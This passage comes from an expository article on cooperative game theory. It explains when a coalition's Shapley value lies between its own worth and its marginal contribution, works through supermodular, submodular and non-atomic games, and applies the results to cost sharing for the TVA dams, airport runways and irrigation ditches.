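The lower limit, v(S), is the sum of the dividends of all coalitions inside S. The upper limit, v(N) − v(N\S), is the sum of the dividends of all coalitions with at least one member in S, because v(N) is the sum of all dividends and subtracting v(N\S) removes those of coalitions entirely outside S.

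| Members of T | Part of d(T) in the lower limit | Part in the payment to S | Part in the upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in S | All | All | All |
| Some in S, some outside | None | The fraction of T's members who are in S | All |
| All outside S | None | None | None |

The lower limit, the payment and the upper limit differ only in how much they include of the dividends from coalitions that contain both members of S and outsiders. For the pair {1, 2} in the running example, the dividend of 12 comes from inside the pair, and the dividends of 18 and 30 come from links with player 3. The lower limit excludes those two dividends and is 12. The payment includes half of each, giving 12 + 9 + 15 = 36, and the upper limit includes both in full, giving 12 + 18 + 30 = 60.

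If no dividend is negative, both limits follow because a fraction of a non-negative number lies between zero and that number. The same condition gives a narrower range for a single player, who receives 1/t of the dividend of each t-player coalition they belong to. For coalitions of two or more players, this fraction is between 1/n and one half, so the player's payment lies between 1/n and one half of the way from the lower limit to the upper one. In Tefagh's game, where only the full group produces a gain, the payment is exactly 1/n of the way.

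This argument does not cover every supermodular game, because some have negative dividends. Suppose each of three players makes nothing alone, each pair makes 1/2, and all three together make 1. A player adds 0 to the empty coalition and 1/2 to any other, so the game is supermodular. Each pair has a dividend of 1/2, and these sum to 3/2, so the dividend of the full group is 1 − 3/2 = −1/2.

Each player receives 1/4 + 1/4 − 1/6 = 1/3, which is still between the limits of 0 and 1/2. But because one term is negative, one can no longer prove the limits by checking each dividend separately. The payment is also two thirds of the way from the lower limit to the upper, which would be impossible for a single player if no dividend were negative. Shapley's proof, which compares orders of joining, covers this game because it makes no assumption about the signs of the dividends.

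With negative dividends, an unequal split can also give a player more than the upper limit. Dehez gives a supermodular game in which single players make nothing, the pairs {1, 2} and {1, 3} make 1 each, the pair {2, 3} makes 2, and all three players make 3. The full group has a dividend of −1. Suppose player 1 takes all of the dividends of {1, 2} and {1, 3}, and player 2 takes the dividend of {2, 3} and bears the −1. Players 1, 2 and 3 then receive 2, 1 and 0. Player 1's upper limit is 1, because the total would fall from 3 to 2 if player 1 left. The equal split gives player 1 a payment of 2/3, which is within the limit.

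Games like these are fairly common. In *Comparing the nucleolus and the Shapley value of 3-player transferable utility games*, Dehez and Pacini (2025) rescale superadditive three-player games so that single players are worth 0 and the full group is worth 1. If the pairs are worth a ≤ b ≤ c, the game is supermodular when b + c ≤ 1 and has no negative dividends when a + b + c ≤ 1. If all possible pair worths are equally likely, two thirds of the supermodular games have no negative dividends. Dehez and Pacini put this share at 20% in their earlier article, but that is the share among all superadditive three-player games with a non-empty core.

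### When every coalition receives the midpoint

Suppose that only individuals and pairs have non-zero dividends. A pair with one member in S and one outside then contributes nothing to the lower limit, half its dividend to the payment and all of it to the upper limit. An individual's dividend is either in all three amounts or in none of them. The payment is therefore exactly halfway between the limits:

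φ(S) = [v(S) + v(N) − v(N\S)] / 2.

This explains the payments in the running example, where all the gains come from pairs. The pair {2, 3}, for instance, has limits of 30 and 60 and receives 45.

Deng and Papadimitriou (1994), in *On the Complexity of Cooperative Solution Concepts*, used such games to divide the income from a highway network among cities. Each highway joins two cities and earns a fixed amount, and a group of cities can claim the income from the highways among them. The Shapley value gives each city half the income from every highway that reaches it. A group therefore receives its own worth plus half the income from the highways that connect it to other cities. The calculation takes about n² steps for n cities, so it remains practical with many players. *A Tractable Class of Cooperative Games Defined by Directed Networks* (2026) uses a game of this type to model interactions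 within a coalition.

The midpoint formula holds even if some pairs have negative dividends, but the upper limit can then be below the lower one. This happens when the highways between S and the other cities lose money overall, so S and the others would earn more in total by separating. Deng and Papadimitriou proved that in these games the core is empty if this happens for even one coalition, and otherwise contains the Shapley value.

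Every coalition also receives the midpoint in some games with larger dividends. *On the coincidence of the Prenucleolus and the Shapley Value* (Kar, Mitra and Mutuswami, 2005) proves this for games in which each player i has a constant c_i such that, for every coalition S without i, the amount i adds to S plus the amount i adds to the other players outside S equals c_i.

A short proof pairs each order of joining with its reverse. The players who arrive before i in one order arrive after i in the other, so i's payments in the two orders sum to c_i. Averaging over all orders gives φ_i = c_i/2. In an order where the members of S arrive first, they receive v(S) in total, and in the reverse order they receive v(N) − v(N\S). These two amounts add up to the sum of c_i over the members of S, which is 2φ(S), so φ(S) is the midpoint of the two amounts.

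For example, suppose that four players make 2 together, any three make 1, and smaller coalitions make nothing. Individuals and pairs have a dividend of 0, each coalition of three has a dividend of 1, and the full group has a dividend of −2. A player adds 0 when joining no one or one other player, and 1 when joining two or three others, so the game is supermodular. The amounts a player adds when joining no one and when joining three others sum to 1, as do the amounts for joining one other and two others. Each player receives 1/2, halfway between the limits of 0 and 1, and any three players receive 3/2, halfway between the limits of 1 and 2.

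The condition is also necessary. If every coalition receives the midpoint, then v(S) − v(N\S) = 2φ(S) − v(N). Adding player i to S raises the right side by 2φ_i, for any S that excludes i. It raises the left side by what i adds to S plus what i adds to the other players outside S, so these two contributions always sum to 2φ_i.

At the midpoint, S and the outsiders receive equal amounts above their worths, and any other division of their joint gain would leave one side with less. This connects the Shapley value to the nucleolus, the division that maximizes the smallest amount any coalition receives above its worth, then the next smallest, and so on. Kar and colleagues proved that the two divisions coincide whenever their condition holds.

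### Gains that need all three players

The midpoint result fails in the running example if the three players make 72 together instead of 60 and the other worths stay the same. The full group then has a dividend of 12, and each player receives 4 of it, so the payments rise from 15, 21 and 24 to 19, 25 and 28.

| Coalition | Lower limit | Shapley payment | Midpoint | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
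| 1 | 0 | 19 | 21 | 42 |
| 2 | 0 | 25 | 27 | 54 |
| 3 | 0 | 28 | 30 | 60 |
| 12 | 12 | 44 | 42 | 72 |
| 13 | 18 | 47 | 45 | 72 |
| 23 | 30 | 53 | 51 | 72 |

Player 1's upper limit rises by the full 12, from 30 to 42, so the midpoint between the limits rises by 6. Player 1's payment rises by only 4, because the three players who create the new gain share it equally. Each single player's payment is therefore 2 below the midpoint, and each pair's payment, which includes two thirds of the new gain, is 2 above it.

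A negative dividend has the opposite effect. If the full group made 54, its dividend would be −6 and the game would still be supermodular. Player 1's limits would be 0 and 24, and the payment would be 13, which is 1 above the midpoint. In any three-player game, a single player's distance from the midpoint is one sixth of the absolute value of the full group's dividend.

The nucleolus also differs from the Shapley value when the full group makes 72. Dehez and Pacini's formula for the nucleolus gives players 1, 2 and 3 payments of 21, 25.5 and 25.5. Player 1 and the pair {2, 3} then each receive 21 more than their worth, compared with 19 and 23 more under the Shapley value. Player 3, who belongs to the two most productive pairs, receives 2.5 less than under the Shapley value.

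## When is a coalition paid exactly its own worth, or exactly its marginal contribution?

In a supermodular game, a coalition S receives exactly its own worth, or exactly its final marginal contribution, only if S and the outsiders gain nothing by working together. If they do gain, the Shapley value gives part of the gain to each side.

A coalition S is a closed group if this joint gain is zero, so that v(N) = v(S) + v(N\S). Suppose players 1 and 2 make 10 together, players 3 and 4 make 20 together, and there are no other gains. All four make 30, so {1, 2} and {3, 4} are both closed. The Shapley value splits each pair's income equally, giving the players 5, 5, 10 and 10. Players 1 and 2 receive 10 between them, which is both what they could make together without the others and what the full group would lose without them.

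### The equality theorem

In a supermodular game, four conditions on a coalition S are equivalent:

1. φ(S) = v(S).
2. φ(S) = v(N) − v(N\S).
3. S is a closed group.
4. v(T) = v(T∩S) + v(T\S) for every coalition T.

Condition 3 is a single equation about the full group. Condition 4 looks much stronger because it requires that members of S and outsiders gain nothing from cooperating in any coalition.

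To derive condition 4 from condition 3, let g(T) be the gain from joining S's part of T to the rest of T:

g(T) = v(T) − v(T∩S) − v(T\S).

When a member i of S joins T, v(T) changes by what i adds to T, v(T∩S) changes by what i adds to T∩S, and v(T\S) stays the same. Since T contains T∩S, supermodularity makes the first change at least as large as the second, so the gain g(T) does not fall. The same reasoning applies when an outsider joins, so the gain never falls as T grows. It starts at 0 for the empty coalition and ends at v(N) − v(S) − v(N\S) for the full group. If S is closed, the final value is 0, so the gain is 0 for every T.

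Under condition 4, a member of S adds the same amount whether or not any outsiders are present. The members of S therefore receive v(S) in total in every order of joining, so their average total is also v(S). Setting T = N in condition 4 shows that v(S) equals v(N) − v(N\S), so conditions 1 and 2 both follow.

Conditions 1 and 2 each imply condition 3. In every order, S receives at least v(S) and at most v(N) − v(N\S). Under condition 1, the average is v(S), so S must receive exactly v(S) in every order. When all the outsiders come before S, S receives v(N) − v(N\S), so this amount equals v(S) and S is closed. Under condition 2, the average is the upper limit, v(N) − v(N\S), so S must receive that amount in every order. When the members of S come first, they receive v(S), so the two amounts are again equal.

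Maschler and colleagues proved in 1967 that conditions 3 and 4 are equivalent, using an argument that they credit to Y. Kannai. For a coalition and its outsiders, it applies the definition of supermodularity twice:

v(T) + v(S) ≤ v(T∩S) + v(T∪S),

v(T∪S) + v(N\S) ≤ v(T\S) + v(N).

Adding the two lines and cancelling v(T∪S) gives

v(T) − v(T∩S) − v(T\S) ≤ v(N) − v(S) − v(N\S).

The left side is never negative, because a supermodular game is superadditive. If S is closed, the right side is 0, so the left side is 0 too. Kannai's argument does not involve adding players one at a time, so it also works with infinitely many players.

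The theorem can fail without supermodularity. In Strass's game, a coalition is worth 1 if it contains player 1 and at least one of the other two players, and 0 otherwise. The pair {1, 2} is closed and worth 1, but it receives only 5/6.

The steps that involve payments require only that every order has a positive probability, so the theorem holds for every weighted Shapley value with positive weights. It fails if only one order of joining is used. In the running example, the order 1, 3, 2 gives players 1 and 3 exactly the 18 they could make together without player 2, although they and player 2 gain 42 by working together.

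### Players who receive their final marginal contribution

For a single player, condition 4 means that the player adds the same amount to every coalition. In a supermodular game, a player's Shapley value equals their final marginal contribution if and only if this condition holds.

Shapley's cornfield game shows how demanding this condition is. Suppose each peasant adds 1 to the crop if the landlord takes part and nothing otherwise, regardless of how many other peasants work the field. Because the amount a peasant adds depends on whether the landlord is present, each peasant receives only 1/2, although the crop would fall by 1 if that peasant left. The landlord receives the other half of the crop.

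If all the players, or all but one, receive their final marginal contributions, the game must be additive. Each of those n − 1 players adds a constant amount to every coalition they join, so a coalition's worth is the sum of its members' constants, plus the remaining player's own worth if that player belongs to it.

Ostroy and Song (2025), in *Positively Homogeneous Saddle-Functions and Euler's Theorem in Games*, consider players who report how much they value each joint plan, after which the group picks the plan with the highest total. A player who receives their full contribution cannot gain by misreporting, because their payment is the group's total minus what the others could make alone, and their report cannot change the amount subtracted. The player therefore wants the group to choose the plan that is truly best. In a supermodular game that is not additive, no division of v(N) can give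 every player this incentive, because the final marginal contributions sum to more than v(N).

### Dividing a game into closed groups

If S is closed, the game consists of two separate games, one among the members of S and one among the outsiders. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded cooperative game theory in the 1940s, called such a game decomposable. A game can also have more than two parts. Maschler and colleagues showed that a supermodular game decomposes into the parts T_1, …, T_u exactly when

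v(N) = v(T_1) + … + v(T_u).

Checking a proposed division into four parts therefore requires only five worths, however many players there are.

Since the Shapley value of a supermodular game is in the core, the closed groups are the coalitions that are tight under it, meaning that they receive exactly their own worth. Unions and intersections of tight coalitions are tight, and the players outside a closed group also form a closed group. Every supermodular game therefore has a single finest division into closed groups, which puts two players in the same part if no closed group contains one without the other. *Attaining Fairness in Communication for Omniscience* (2019) identifies this division in a game whose players are devices that exchange data until each device has all of it.

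One can calculate the Shapley value separately for each part, because what a player adds never depends on players in other parts. With 20 players in four parts of five, this requires the worths of 124 coalitions instead of 1,048,575. *Fairness in Multiterminal Data Compression* (2018) uses this method to divide the work of encoding data from many sources.

Chang and Kan (1994), in *A Study on Decomposable Convex Games*, proved that requiring each part to divide exactly its own worth does not change the core or the Shapley value of a decomposable game. This result does not need supermodularity because it already assumes condition 4. Their corresponding results for the bargaining set and the nucleolus do assume supermodularity.

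Closed groups also determine the dimension of the core. Every core division satisfies x(N) = v(N), so the core of a game with n players has at most n − 1 dimensions. Shapley (1971) proved that a supermodular game is decomposable exactly when its core has fewer than n − 1 dimensions.

By the equality theorem, the core has dimension n − 1 exactly when N and the empty coalition are the only closed coalitions. If another coalition S is closed, its upper and lower limits coincide, so every core division gives S exactly v(S). This extra equation removes at least one dimension. If no other coalition is closed, the Shapley value pays every coalition except N and the empty one more than its worth. One can then change the payments slightly in any direction that preserves their total without leaving the core, so the core has dimension n − 1.

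The core has n − k dimensions if the finest division has k parts. Maschler and colleagues showed that the core of a decomposable game consists of all combinations of the core payoffs of its parts, and a part with m players that does not decompose further contributes m − 1 dimensions. In the example with two pairs, player 1 can receive anything from 0 to 10 and player 3 anything from 0 to 20, with their partners receiving the rest, so the core is a rectangle, with two dimensions instead of three. In an additive game every player is a separate part, and the core is a single point. Madiman describes decomposability as a measure of how much "additivity" a game has.

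The Shapley value pays a closed group exactly its own worth, so averaging it with any rule that pays the group less gives the group a reason to leave. Suppose players 1 and 2 make 1 together and player 3 adds nothing to any coalition. The Shapley value gives the pair 1, while an equal split among the three players gives it 2/3. *Stable Allocations, Unstable Payment Paths* considers a weighted average of the two, with weight 3/4 on the Shapley value in this game and 1/4 on the equal split. The pair then receives 11/12, which is less than it can make without player 3. The same problem arises with any positive weight on the equal split.

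In a supermodular game, the nucleolus and the Shapley value give exactly v(S) to the same coalitions S. The nucleolus belongs to the kernel, a set of divisions that, for every pair of players, balance what each could gain without the other. Maschler and colleagues proved that the kernel of a supermodular game lies in the core's relative interior (its interior within its own dimensions). The Shapley value lies there too, because it is an average of the core's corners that gives each one positive weight. A division in the relative interior gives S exactly v(S) only if every core division does, which again means that S is closed.

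### When a coalition is almost closed

If S and the outsiders gain only a little from each other, S's payment must be close to its worth. The argument about orders of joining also shows how close. Let

d = v(N) − v(S) − v(N\S) and p = |S|! (n − |S|)! / n!.

Here d is the joint gain and p is the probability that all the outsiders arrive before any member of S. S receives v(S) + d in those orders and at least v(S) in every other order, so on average it receives at least v(S) + p·d.

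The members of S also have probability p of arriving before all the outsiders. In those orders they receive v(S), and in every other order they receive at most v(S) + d. Together,

v(S) + p·d ≤ φ(S) ≤ v(S) + (1 − p)·d.

Suppose that players 2 and 3 in the example with two pairs form a link worth 6. The full group now makes 36. The pair {1, 2} is still worth 10, but its final marginal contribution is 16. With d = 6 and p = (2 × 2)/24 = 1/6, its payment must be between 11 and 15. The Shapley value splits the link equally between players 2 and 3, so players 1 to 4 receive 5, 8, 13 and 10, and the pair {1, 2} receives 13.

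The bounds use only three worths and the sizes of the groups, so they do not depend on which players create the gain. In every row of the next table, {1, 2} makes 10, {3, 4} makes 20 and all four players make 36. The games differ only in which players create the extra 6.

| Players who can make the extra 6 | Shapley payment to {1, 2} |
|---|---|
| 3 and 4, with the help of either 1 or 2 | 11 |
| 2, 3 and 4 together | 12 |
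| 2 and 3 together | 13 |
| 1, 2 and 3 together | 14 |
| 1 and 2, with the help of either 3 or 4 | 15 |

All five games are supermodular. In the first, players 1 and 2 can replace each other in producing the extra gain. They receive all of it if they both arrive after players 3 and 4, and none of it in any other order, so their payment equals the lower bound. The last game swaps the roles of the two pairs, and the payment to players 1 and 2 equals the upper bound. Similar games reach the bounds for coalitions of any size, so this information alone cannot give tighter bounds.

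In large games, the bounds can be too wide to be useful. For a coalition of 10 players out of 20, p is 1/184,756, so the theorem guarantees the coalition almost none of the joint gain. The bounds are much narrower if no dividend is negative. The joint gain d is the sum of the dividends from coalitions that contain both members of S and outsiders. S receives the smallest fraction of a dividend when the coalition consists of one member of S and all the outsiders, and the largest when it consists of all of S and one outsider. Its share of d is therefore between 1/(n − |S| + 1) and |S|/(|S| + 1). For 10 players out of 20, the share is between 1/11 and 10/11. For the pair in the example, it is between 1/3 and 2/3, which gives payments between 12 and 14. The first and last games in the table fall outside this range because each has a negative dividend.

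When the joint gain d is small, the two sides can also reasonably be treated as separate games. Kannai's inequality shows that the members of S and the outsiders in any coalition T gain at most d from each other. Outsiders can therefore raise the marginal contribution of a member of S by at most d, and can never lower it. In the example with the link, treating the two pairs as separate games gives the players 5, 5, 10 and 10. Players 2 and 3 each receive 3 less than their Shapley values in the full game, which is within the limit of 6.

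### Do large numbers close the gap?

In a supermodular game, a player's average marginal contribution generally differs from its final marginal contribution, even in a large group where no single player matters much.

Suppose a coalition of s players earns s². A player who joins s others adds 2s + 1, which grows with s, so the game is supermodular. All n players together earn n², and by symmetry each receives a Shapley value of n. Without one player, the others would earn (n − 1)², so each player's marginal contribution to the full group is 2n − 1.

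| Number of players | Payment to each | Final marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 10 | 19 |
| 100 | 100 | 199 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,999 |

As n grows, the gap between the two amounts grows and their ratio approaches 2. Ostroy and Song use the term "Euler gap" for the sum of the final marginal contributions minus the total to be divided. Here it is n(2n − 1) − n² = n(n − 1), which is almost as large as the total when n is large.

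To see where the factor of 2 comes from, suppose that a coalition's worth depends only on its shares x_1, …, x_m of m resources, so that v(S) = f(x_1, …, x_m). Each resource has many owners with tiny holdings. By the time a fraction t of the players have arrived in a random order, they very probably own close to a fraction t of every resource. A player who arrives then adds approximately their holdings multiplied by the slopes of f at the point (t, …, t), where the slope f_j is the rate at which worth rises with resource j. Averaging over all arrival times gives

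φ(S) ≈ ∫ Σ x_j f_j(t, …, t) dt, with t running from 0 to 1.

*Values of Games with Infinitely Many Players* (Neyman, 2001) calls this the diagonal formula. If f has continuous slopes, the error tends to zero as the largest individual holding tends to zero.

In the example, rescaling the total to 1 gives f(x) = x², with slope 2t at time t. The average slope is 1 and the final slope is 2. More generally, in a supermodular game the slope f_j never falls as a coalition acquires more of any resource, so an owner of resource j receives less than their final marginal contribution unless f_j is the same at the start, when no one has arrived, as at the end. In that case, f_j is also the same everywhere in between. Even in a very large group, then, small players' Shapley values equal their final marginal contributions only if they add the same amount to every coalition.

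### A continuum of players and constant returns

The gap can disappear in large games that are not supermodular. Economists have long argued that a competitive market pays each input its marginal product. These payments add up to the total output only if production has constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling all the inputs doubles the output. Aumann and Shapley proved a corresponding result for cooperative games in *Values of Non-Atomic Games, IV* (1970).

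Aumann and Shapley studied games with a continuum of players, like the points on a line, where no single player is large enough to affect the total. Such a game has constant returns if a representative sample containing a fraction t of any coalition is worth a fraction t as much as the whole coalition. They proved that if a game with constant returns is also superadditive and sufficiently smooth, its core contains exactly one division, the Shapley value.

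For a worth of the form f(x_1, …, x_m), the proof is short. Let a be the list of S's shares and e the list (1, …, 1), which represents the whole population. Consider a coalition that contains a fraction t of everyone and a small extra fraction r of S. By superadditivity and constant returns,

f(te + ra) ≥ f(te) + f(ra) = f(te) + r·v(S).

If we subtract f(te), divide by r and let r shrink to zero, we find that the slope of f in the direction a is at least v(S). Under constant returns, this slope is the same for every t, so it equals its average over t, which is φ(S). Hence φ(S) ≥ v(S), and the Shapley value is in the core.

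Now let μ be any core division. We can choose the coalition so that it receives tμ(N) + rμ(S), which must be at least f(te + ra). Since tμ(N) = t·v(N) = f(te), μ(S) is at least the same slope, φ(S). The outsiders likewise receive at least φ(N\S). Total payments are the same under μ and φ, so neither inequality can be strict, and μ(S) = φ(S).

Suppose a coalition with a share x of the labour and a share y of the land produces √(xy). Its Shapley value is (x + y)/2. A group with 1% of the labour and no land receives 0.5% of the output, and output would fall by 0.501% if it left. The two amounts are nearly equal because the group is small. All the workers together receive half of the output, although output would fall to zero if they left.

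A representative half of this population is a closed group, since it and the other half can each produce half of the output. But a coalition with the labour of one half and the land of the other produces 1/2, although neither the labour nor the land can produce anything alone. Condition 3 of the equality theorem therefore holds without condition 4, which is possible only because the game is not supermodular.

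Aumann and Shapley applied their theorem to producers who pool and reallocate their raw materials to maximise total output. Neyman notes that every game derived from a market with a continuum of traders is superadditive and has constant returns. Such games may not be smooth, however. Suppose that each flight needs one pilot and one navigator and earns 1. With k of each, the group earns k, and each person receives 1/2 by symmetry. If any one person left, a flight would be grounded, so each has a final marginal contribution of 1, however large k is. The worth has a kink at equal numbers, because adding a pilot leaves earnings unchanged while removing one reduces earnings by 1.

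In the continuum version of this game, the core contains every division that pays all pilots one wage and all navigators another, provided the two wages sum to 1. Neyman reports a theorem of Sergiu Hart that covers such kinks. If the Shapley values of finite approximations to the game converge, their limit is the core's centre of symmetry, which here gives each person 1/2. Ostroy and Song likewise stress that a continuum of players does not by itself ensure that individuals receive their marginal contributions.

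Constant returns also matter for whether the core is non-empty. *The Core of a Class of Non-Atomic Games* (Einy, Moreno and Shitovitz, 1997) considers games in which a coalition's worth is a continuous, concave, non-decreasing function f of its shares. It proves that the core is non-empty exactly when f(t, …, t) = t·f(1, …, 1) for every t between 0 and 1. Concavity ensures that a representative fraction t of the players can make at least a fraction t of the total. If they could make more, they and the remaining players could separately make more than v(N) in total, so no division of v(N) could give both groups what they can make alone.

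### Constant returns and supermodularity together

A smooth game can have both constant returns and supermodularity only if it is additive. Suppose that each player owns just one resource and that f has continuous second derivatives. Euler's identity for functions with constant returns is

f(x) = Σ x_j f_j(x).

Differentiating both sides with respect to x_i gives f_i = f_i + Σ x_j f_ij, where f_ij is the rate at which the slope f_i changes with x_j. Therefore

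Σ x_j f_ij(x) = 0.

In a supermodular game, a small group of owners of resource i adds at least as much value after some owners of resource j have joined as before, so f_ij cannot be negative. This includes the case i = j, because each resource has many owners. If all the shares x_j are positive, the sum of x_j f_ij over j can be zero only if every f_ij is zero. The slopes of f are then constant, and the game is additive.

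This conclusion does not apply to the labour and land example because each extra unit of labour on the same land adds less than the one before, so f_ij is negative when i and j are both labour.

The equality theorem gives the same result without derivatives. With constant returns, a representative half of the population is a closed group. If the game is also supermodular, condition 4 implies that no coalition gains from combining resources from the two halves. A coalition that takes one resource from the first half and the others from the second is therefore worth only the sum of its two parts. Repeating the argument separates all the resources, and by constant returns the worth of each resource alone is proportional to its amount, so the game is additive. Since this proof allows kinks, it also shows that the game with pilots and navigators cannot be supermodular.

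## What changes when each newcomer adds less than the last?

In a submodular game, a player's marginal contribution never rises as the coalition grows, and the two limits on a coalition's payment change places:

v(N) − v(N\S) ≤ φ(S) ≤ v(S).

The earlier proof works with its inequalities reversed. The members of S now add the most, v(S) in total, when they all arrive before the other players, and the least, v(N) − v(N\S), when they all arrive after them. Both limits hold in every order, so they also hold for the average over all orders, which is the total Shapley value of S.

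### The dual game

The reversed bound also follows from the supermodular one. The dual of a game v is the game v* in which each coalition is worth its final marginal contribution in v:

v*(S) = v(N) − v(N\S).

When player i joins S in the dual game, the worth rises by

v*(S∪i) − v*(S) = v(N\S) − v(N\(S∪i)).

The right side is what i adds, in the original game, to all the players who are neither in S nor i. That group shrinks as S grows. So if i adds less to larger groups in the original game, i adds more to larger groups in the dual. The dual of a submodular game is therefore supermodular, and vice versa.

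The original game and its dual have the same Shapley value. For any joining order, a player adds exactly as much in the dual as in the original game with the order reversed. The Shapley value averages these contributions over all orders, which include the reverse of each order, so the averages are equal.

If v is submodular, its dual v* is supermodular, so φ(S) lies between v*(S) and v*(N) − v*(N\S). Writing these amounts in terms of v gives the reversed bound, v(N) − v(N\S) ≤ φ(S) ≤ v(S).

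In the dual of the running example, player 1 adds 30 to the empty coalition, 18 to player 2, 12 to player 3, and 0 to players 2 and 3 together. These are the original four amounts in reverse order. Player 1's Shapley value is still 15.

The equality theorem also holds in submodular games, where the total a coalition receives equals either limit only if the coalition is a closed group. This follows because a coalition S is a closed group in the dual exactly when it is one in the original game, since both conditions reduce to v(N) = v(S) + v(N\S).

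Superadditivity is weaker than supermodularity, and the dual of a superadditive game need not be subadditive. Pintér (2015), in *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value*, gives a superadditive game in which single players are worth nothing, the pairs {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3} are worth 3, 1 and 2, and all three players together are worth 4. In the dual, players 1 and 3 are worth 2 and 1 alone but 4 together, so merging raises their total.

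### Sharing costs

If v(S) is the cost of serving S, the reversed bound is good news for everyone who has to pay. Young (1985), in *Cost Allocation*, describes the two limits as tests of whether charges are acceptable:

- Under the stand-alone cost test, no group pays more than it would cost to serve that group by itself.
- Under the incremental cost test, every group pays at least the amount it adds to the total cost, v(N) − v(N\S).

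If the charges cover the total cost exactly, the stand-alone and incremental tests are equivalent, because when one group pays more than its stand-alone cost, the other players pay less than they add to the total cost. The tests appeal to different motives, though, since a group that fails the stand-alone test would do better to leave, while the others partly subsidize a group that fails the incremental test. The charges that pass for every group form the core of the cost game, with the inequalities reversed because players want to pay less. If costs are submodular, the Shapley value is always in the core.

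This also follows from the savings. By buying together, the members of S save the sum of their individual costs minus v(S). If costs are submodular, these savings form a supermodular game, and its Shapley value gives each player their individual cost minus their Shapley charge. So S pays at most its stand-alone cost exactly when it receives at least the savings its members could make without the others.

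The tests are older than the theory of the core. When the United States created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933, the law required it to divide the cost of its dams among their purposes. Ransmeier argued in a 1942 economic study that no purpose or combination of purposes should be charged more than the cost of an alternative site serving it alone.

In 1975 the economist Gerald Faulhaber used the same comparisons to define cross-subsidy, in which customers of one service pay part of the cost of another. Australia's competition regulator, the ACCC, uses the stand-alone test to check whether a service is the source of a subsidy and the incremental test to check whether it is the recipient, according to its *Tests for assessing cross subsidy in Australia*. Young explains that if a regulated monopoly earns more from some group of its products than their stand-alone cost, a competitor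 can undercut those prices and take the business. When costs are subadditive, so that producing separately never saves money, the monopoly must then sell its remaining products at a loss.

Thirty years after the original article, Faulhaber (2005), in *Cross-Subsidy Analysis with More Than Two Services*, found that regulators routinely cited the tests but often misapplied them. With more than two services, it is easy to overlook a group. Young's figures for the TVA, which cover three purposes and give costs in millions of dollars, provide an example.

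| Purposes served | Stand-alone cost |
|---|---|
| Navigation | 163.5 |
| Flood control | 140.8 |
| Power | 250.1 |
| Navigation and flood control | 301.6 |
| Navigation and power | 378.8 |
| Flood control and power | 367.4 |
| All three | 412.6 |

These costs are submodular. The Shapley value assigns 117.8 to navigation, 100.8 to flood control and 194.0 to power, and every group passes both tests. Young then supposes that an overrun raises the total cost to 515.0 and leaves the other costs unchanged. The costs are no longer submodular, because flood control now adds 136.2 to the cost of navigation and power together but only 117.3 to the cost of power alone.

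The Shapley value divides the overrun equally, which raises the combined charge for navigation and power to 380.1. These two purposes could be served without flood control for 378.8, so their combined charge fails the stand-alone test. Each of the three purposes still pays less than its stand-alone cost, so checking them individually would not reveal the failure.

The Shapley charges here pass both tests even at some totals where the costs are not submodular. The costs are submodular up to a total of 496.1, the Shapley charges pass both tests up to 513.1, and at least one division of the cost passes them up to 519.6.

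Engineers usually use the τ-value to divide the cost of a dam among its purposes. It sets each purpose's charge the same fraction of the way from its incremental cost to its stand-alone cost. With the original TVA figures, it gives charges of about 117.5, 99.2 and 196.0, close to the Shapley charges. Oddly, though, a cost overrun can lower a charge. If the total rises by another 3 from 515.0, the charge for power falls by about 0.2, whereas the Shapley value would raise every charge by 1.

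Young proved that, in general, no rule for five or more players can pass both tests whenever that is possible and also ensure that raising a coalition's cost never lowers the charge to any of its members. When costs are submodular, the Shapley value meets all these conditions, which is a strong argument for using it in that case.

### An airport runway

Suppose three airlines share a runway. Airline 1 needs a short one that costs 6, airline 2 needs a longer one that costs 12, and airline 3 needs the full length, which costs 20. A coalition needs a runway long enough for its largest aircraft, so its cost is the largest of its members' individual costs. An airline that joins a coalition adds only the cost of the extra length it needs. This added cost never rises as the coalition grows, so the costs are submodular.

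The Shapley value splits the cost of each runway section equally among the airlines that use it. All three airlines use the first section, which costs 6, so each pays 2. Airlines 2 and 3 use the next section, which also costs 6, so each pays 3. Only airline 3 uses the last section, so it pays the full cost of 8. In total, the three airlines pay 2, 5 and 13, respectively.

| Coalition | Incremental cost | Shapley charge | Stand-alone cost |
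|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 12 |
| 3 | 8 | 13 | 20 |
| 12 | 0 | 7 | 12 |
| 13 | 8 | 15 | 20 |
| 23 | 14 | 18 | 20 |
| 123 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The equal split of each section follows from duality. In a one-section game, a coalition must pay for the section if it contains at least one of the section's users. In the dual game, a coalition is worth the section's price only if it contains all of the users, and the Shapley value divides that price equally among them. A game and its dual have the same Shapley value, so the split is also equal in the one-section game. *The Shapley value for airport and irrigation games* (Márkus, Pintér and Radványi, 2026) shows that every airport game is a sum of one-section games.

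The two tests can also be understood section by section. The incremental cost of a coalition includes only the sections that no outsider uses, while its stand-alone cost includes every section that any member uses. For a section shared with outsiders, the coalition pays a fraction of the price equal to its share of the users. The same fractions determined where the payment fell between its limits in supermodular games without negative dividends, but here the full price of a shared section counts toward the stand-alone cost, which is the upper limit.

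This rule was considered for airports before anyone connected it with game theory. Márkus and colleagues trace it to work by Baker in 1965 and Thompson in 1971. In *A Simple Expression for the Shapley Value in a Special Case*, Littlechild and Owen (1973) proved that it gives the Shapley value whenever serving a group costs as much as serving its largest member alone.

The result makes the Shapley value practical for very large games. Young reproduces figures for Birmingham airport in 1968–69, when eleven types of aircraft made 13,572 landings. Each landing is a player, so there are far too many coalitions to list, but the rule needs only eleven sections. It charges £4.86 for a landing by a Fokker Friendship, which needs the cheapest runway, and £162.24 for a Boeing 707, which needs the most expensive. The total charge for the 22 landings by 707s is about £3,569. Removing all 22 would reduce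 the annual cost of the runway by £2,236, but removing any one of them would save nothing. Testing each landing separately would therefore reveal very little about whether the charges for the 707s cover the cost they add.

The same rule works when the facility branches, as an irrigation ditch does. In an example from Márkus and colleagues, farm 1 has its own branch, which costs 12. Farms 2 and 3 share a section that costs 5, and a further section that costs 8 serves only farm 3. The farms pay 12, 2.5 and 10.5 respectively. Because farm 1 forms a closed group, it pays its stand-alone cost, which is also what it adds to the total.

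### Sharing gains

If v(S) is a gain that the members of S could make for themselves, the reversed bound means that every coalition receives at most what it could make alone, and strictly less unless it is a closed group. Unless a submodular game is additive, its core is empty, so no division gives every coalition at least what it could make alone.

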